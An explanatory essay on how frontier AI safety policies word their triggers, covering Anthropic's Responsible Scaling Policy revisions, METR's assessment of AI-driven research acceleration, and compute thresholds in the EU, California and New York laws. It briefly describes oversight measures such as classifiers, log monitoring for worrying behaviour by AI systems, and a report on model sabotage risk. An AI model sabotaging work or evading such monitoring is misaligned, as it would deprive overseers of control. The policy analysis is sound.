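Karnofsky's trigger is a capability threshold, since it describes what a model can do. A company could instead set a *risk threshold*, a limit on expected harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare the two approaches in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024).

Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most 0.001 successful weapons attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. It estimates that 20 people a year would attempt an attack, that the model's advice would raise each person's chance of success from 1% to 6%, and that safeguards would deny the advice to 99 out of 100 of them. The added risk is:

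> 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01 attacks a year

This is ten times the limit. A capability threshold would depend only on the rise from 1% to 6%. The risk calculation is closer to what people care about, because it includes the safeguards and the number of attackers. But nobody knows the number of attackers well, and if it is two instead of 20, the model is within the limit.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

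### "Has", "is found to have" and "cannot be ruled out"

"If a model has capability X" can mean three things in practice, because the people applying the rule know only what their tests have shown.

Karnofsky describes tests that range from easy to run to impractical. In the easiest, testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology that are simpler than advising on a weapon. A model that does badly probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that does well may lack it too. In the least practical, novices would try to make a real weapon with the model's help, which nobody should allow. In between, researchers can have a human expert play the part of the model over Slack to find out which steps novices need help with, then build quick tests around those steps.

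The results can mislead in both directions. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly, or pass because it memorised similar questions during training. Most of the difficulty concerns models that pass the easy tests before anyone has finished a harder one:

| What the tests show | "Has the capability" | "Is found to have it" | "Cannot be ruled out to have it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails the easy tests despite serious effort | Probably false | False | False |
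| It passes the easy tests, and nobody has run a harder one | Unknown | False | True |
| Novices do much better with it in a harmless laboratory study | Probably true | True | True |
| Nobody has tested it | Unknown | False | True |

The bottom row shows why the wording matters. If the trigger is a finding that a model has the capability, a company can avoid having to respond by putting off the expensive study. If the trigger is that the capability "cannot be ruled out", putting off the study makes the safeguards compulsory, so the company has a reason to test. However, Karnofsky thinks companies will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Read literally, the rule would then apply to every model, so it has to state how much confidence is enough. He also suggests a buffer, in which safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest that the capability is near.

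The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used such a buffer. The company could keep a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included classifiers that block help with weapons. That month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the company found that later biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

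A similar problem arose with a threshold for models that automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote on its policy page that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Because the decision required more subjective assessments than the company wanted, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the report it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. Complying when it is unclear whether a trigger has been met is sensible if the required response is only a report, but it is harder to do if the response is a pause.

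### One clause from each of three frameworks

The table compares one clause from each of three companies, using the same questions for each. The OpenAI clause (December 2023) and the Google DeepMind clause (May 2024) are both quoted in Karnofsky's primer. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so their columns illustrate ways of writing a commitment rather than current policy. The third clause comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

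| | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" | The research threshold is met if, among other conditions, "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" |
| What decides the trigger | A score in each of four risk categories, after safeguards | Early-warning tests for "Critical Capability Levels" | The pace of progress against two baselines, and a judgement about its cause |
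| Who decides, and when | OpenAI, with tests at least whenever effective compute doubles | Google DeepMind, aiming to test whenever effective compute grows sixfold | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Response | No deployment above "medium", no further development above "high" | A hold, or additional protocols | A list of plans for security, logging, alignment tests and reports |
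| By when | Before deployment or further development | Before a model reaches the level without suitable safeguards | No date in the policy's threshold table |
| Who outside can verify | Nobody named in the clause | Nobody named in the clause | At least one reviewer, if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions |

*Effective compute* is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency.

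OpenAI's clause has the clearest consequence, because the score determines whether the company may release the model. But the score is "post-mitigation", so it includes a judgement about how well the safeguards work. A company under pressure to launch could lower the score by improving its safeguards or by overestimating them.

Google DeepMind's clause gives the company a choice of responses. One is an additional protocol, such as more precise early-warning tests in the primer's quotation, so the company could respond to a worrying test result by developing a better test. It would still have to ensure that no model reached the critical level without appropriate safeguards, but the framework didn't specify which safeguards each level required. The company decided that case by case and planned to specify them later. Until then, an auditor could have confirmed that the company had responded,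 but couldn't have checked whether the response met the rule's requirements.

Anthropic's clause has the most detailed trigger and the loosest deadline. Its trigger can be written as a formula. Let r be the pace of improvement in AI capabilities as a whole. Let e be the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and f the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The numerical part is:

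> r ≥ 2 × (the larger of e and f)

Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress. Alternatively, Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

"Double" here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computation triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Because progress compounds, doubling that pace gives a yearly gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

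The choice of f can also determine whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year for several generations, then by 15 points a year for three more. If the company attributes the faster period to better methods and more staff, the threshold is 30 points a year. If AI was already contributing significantly, that period can't serve as a baseline, and the threshold is 20. A pace of 25 points a year would cross the lower threshold but not the higher one, even if everyone agreed on the index values.

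### The February 2026 rewrite

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to hold back a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

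In the current text, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

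The recommendations also call for a strong argument from the developer, for example that users won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", instead of fixed safety levels. This standard is closer to a risk threshold and lets a company choose whichever safeguards work. However, Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments.

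*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists the promises that still apply whatever competitors do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at its chemical and biological thresholds, and pursue the relevant goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap at the research threshold. The Roadmap is a public list of targets, which the policy describes as goals rather than "hard commitments".

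An appendix also still includes a duty to delay. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

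This trigger has a default for unknown cases, though the appendix doesn't describe it as one. If Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are, it lacks clear evidence, and the duty doesn't apply. This will often happen, because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret. The duty also ends if Anthropic's own belief changes, which an outsider could check only if the company had written down its reasons at the time.

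### Changes to the weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapons. The other, CB-2, covers novel weapons and has changed during 2026.

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' terms, the CB-2 threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May 2026, a model crosses the threshold only if it could functionally replace the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier. According to the notes in version 3.4, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon's consequences would have to be at least comparable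 to those of Covid-19.

The new wording is easier to apply because testers can check whether a team with the model completes the steps that normally require a leading specialist. The threshold may also be harder to cross, since a model could give such a team valuable help without replacing a specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification in a system card, but wrote on its policy page that the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better. A list of test results that would be judged differently under the new wording would show which description is accurate.

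Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the novel-weapons and research thresholds since the previous report. As a result, "not crossed" may not mean the same thing in successive reports.

### Anthropic's test of a twofold speed-up

The research threshold provides the best-documented case of a trigger approaching and then being declared met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows its wording through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own assessment in the middle of the process:

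| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus warns that it may identify an acceleration only after it has occurred |
| 2 November | The amended prospectus states that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed it |
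| 9 November | A system card states that the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met the threshold |

The disagreement about July was narrow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR had read the private version of the company's report, and Zinner notes that METR calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the line.

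By October the estimate was still close to two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from her colleagues' findings that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

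Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was at least two. Under the earlier formula for acting on an unknown trigger, a company should respond at 40% if failing to respond when it should would be more than one and a half times as bad as responding needlessly. Most people would probably judge that it is in this case, because responding mainly means adding security and logging. The calculation is approximate because METR's comparison with the pace before October 2025 may not match either of the baselines in Anthropic's policy.

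METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports its best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The condition about automation therefore seems easier to establish than the doubling.

An earlier edit to the policy determined whether the company had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and in April version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress. In informal polls and interviews reported by The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI.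 The company would have been far past the threshold if it had measured productivity, but on the progress measure it was at 1.9, just under the threshold of 2.

### What a forecast does to the trigger

Anthropic based its 10 November determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models.

Benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores may respond months late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time. A rule with "observe or expect" avoids this delay by letting expectations count, much as Karnofsky's buffer does.

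But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR couldn't supply these details either. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

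Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable. METR had 11 weeks, internal data and interviews with staff, and it could disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions, which is much better than no outside check. But the public has to rely on METR's judgement, because only METR and Anthropic can tell whether the evidence supports the verdict.

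The forecast also causes a problem later in the policy. The threshold concerns the pace of progress at a company, but version 3.4 also uses it to define a "highly capable" *model*, and the rules on outside review and delay apply to such models. In November, Anthropic had met the threshold, but its newest released model had not. The definition covers a model only if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the threshold, so a Risk Report on the released model probably doesn't need an outside reviewer unless it also covers an internal model that crosses it. The duty to delay might apply sooner, because it includes a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The trigger and the consequence refer to different things, which is the same kind of fault as an approval that doesn't identify the transfer.

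### What followed

At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its internal attacks on its safeguards, and have outsiders review its reports on these measures.

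Anthropic did some of the work before the trigger fired. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months before the target date, the company completed its goal for internal attacks. The goal could be checked because it had a date and required Anthropic to compare an internal method with the combined findings of outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who get past its safeguards. It still left some room for interpretation, because the policy refers to safeguards in general, while the comparison covered only classifiers for biological weapons.

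The 10 November filing said that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, cites the Financial Times for the claim that the company had activated part of its policy by the eve of its share sale, but doesn't specify which part.

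On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced stronger measures. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. It planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect model weights.

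Amodei described the delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk, and the news report doesn't connect it with the policy, so neither shows that the threshold triggered it. The policy allows Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit. An auditor could confirm that the company delayed a training run, but she couldn't conclude that it had to, and she would have no grounds to object if it shortened the delay to two weeks.

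### Legal triggers that count things

Legislators have mostly chosen measurable triggers, such as training compute and revenue. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed later that year, takes a similar approach to large developers.

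| Law | Main countable trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Tell the European Commission within two weeks; report serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
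| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of very large models | Report a safety incident within 72 hours |

These numbers are far easier to check than "could replace a leading specialist". Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixty days are about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is:

> 50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁶

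An inspector with the purchase records and the training log could repeat this calculation. The same machines would cross the European threshold in six days.

However, the count is a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes. In Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, both below California's limit. If AI speeds up research, a fixed limit becomes outdated faster. Faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, so under a law that covers only the size of each training run, regulators would not see that the pace had doubled.

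Revenue thresholds identify companies that can afford compliance staff and spare small ones the paperwork. But they can miss a laboratory that has no sales and uses billions of dollars from investors to train a very capable model. Reporting deadlines apply only after something has gone wrong and someone has discovered it, so they create no duty to prevent the incident.

The EU deals with part of this problem by letting the Commission handle exceptions. A developer above the limit can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit as one that does. The count still settles most cases with little effort. This probably works better than a number alone, provided the Commission hears about models below the limit in time.

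California's SB 53 also gives legal force to some company promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change the framework but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law may not cover every document that a company calls a safety policy. Anthropic states that it handles requirements such as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy may not violate California law.

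Models that a company uses only internally are another difficulty, since the fastest progress METR measured came from unreleased models. In his November essay, Amodei called for stronger risk assessments that cover such models and for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

### Do revisable rules bind anyone?

Critics argue that a company has promised nothing if it writes the trigger, judges whether the trigger has been met, and can rewrite the response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with openly announcing that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argues that it still broke them and that people had relied on them. In a follow-up post, thezvi describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

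The version history gives this argument some support. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In May 2025, it amended a footnote to widen an exception in its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not have to protect against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended the exception to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard.

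Defenders reply that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose the right measures, and that a precise early rule would have locked in mistakes. They too can cite Anthropic's record. An early version of its policy required a sixfold buffer, so tests had to give warning well before a model reached a threshold as training was scaled up. The company later found that its techniques couldn't make such predictions confidently. It also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with ones it considered better. Holding it to the original tests would have made compliance easier to check without making anyone safer. According to thezvi, Karnofsky himself now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and supported the rewrite.

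This defence covers the buffer, the test tasks and the clarification about productivity, where experience showed that a measure was wrong or ambiguous. It doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. The company's reason was competition, which more accurate tests would not have changed. Karnofsky had anticipated this problem in his primer and suggested an escape clause for companies whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking them. Such a clause keeps the duty and makes the exception explicit, so a company has to show that it applies. The new appendix reverses this by requiring Anthropic to delay only if there is clear evidence that no rival is close.

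A precise deadline did make one breach visible. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. If the policy had only required testing "regularly", no one could have identified a three-day delay as a breach. Anthropic explained that the delay had allowed better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The example can also be used against such rules, because three months may have been the wrong limit and Anthropic itself changed the limit it had missed.

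Critics have a harder time explaining why Anthropic declared in November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, that it had met the threshold. If the threshold bound no one, the company had little reason to say so. One possible explanation is that the statement appeared in a prospectus, where a company can be held legally liable for misleading investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. The policy raised the question of whether the threshold had been met, but securities law may have done more to ensure that Anthropic answered it promptly. This would fit Karnofsky's expectation that voluntary commitments need regulation behind them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

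A company could keep the ability to correct its measures and still limit the damage from convenient revisions. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most versions of its policy. These show which words changed, but not whether a model that crossed the old threshold falls short of the new one. When it changes a trigger, a company could judge its current models under both wordings and publish both results, just as the retailer would run two versions of a classifier on the same saved files. It could also apply a weaker consequence only to models whose training starts after the change. Under that rule, the insider exception of May 2025 would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.
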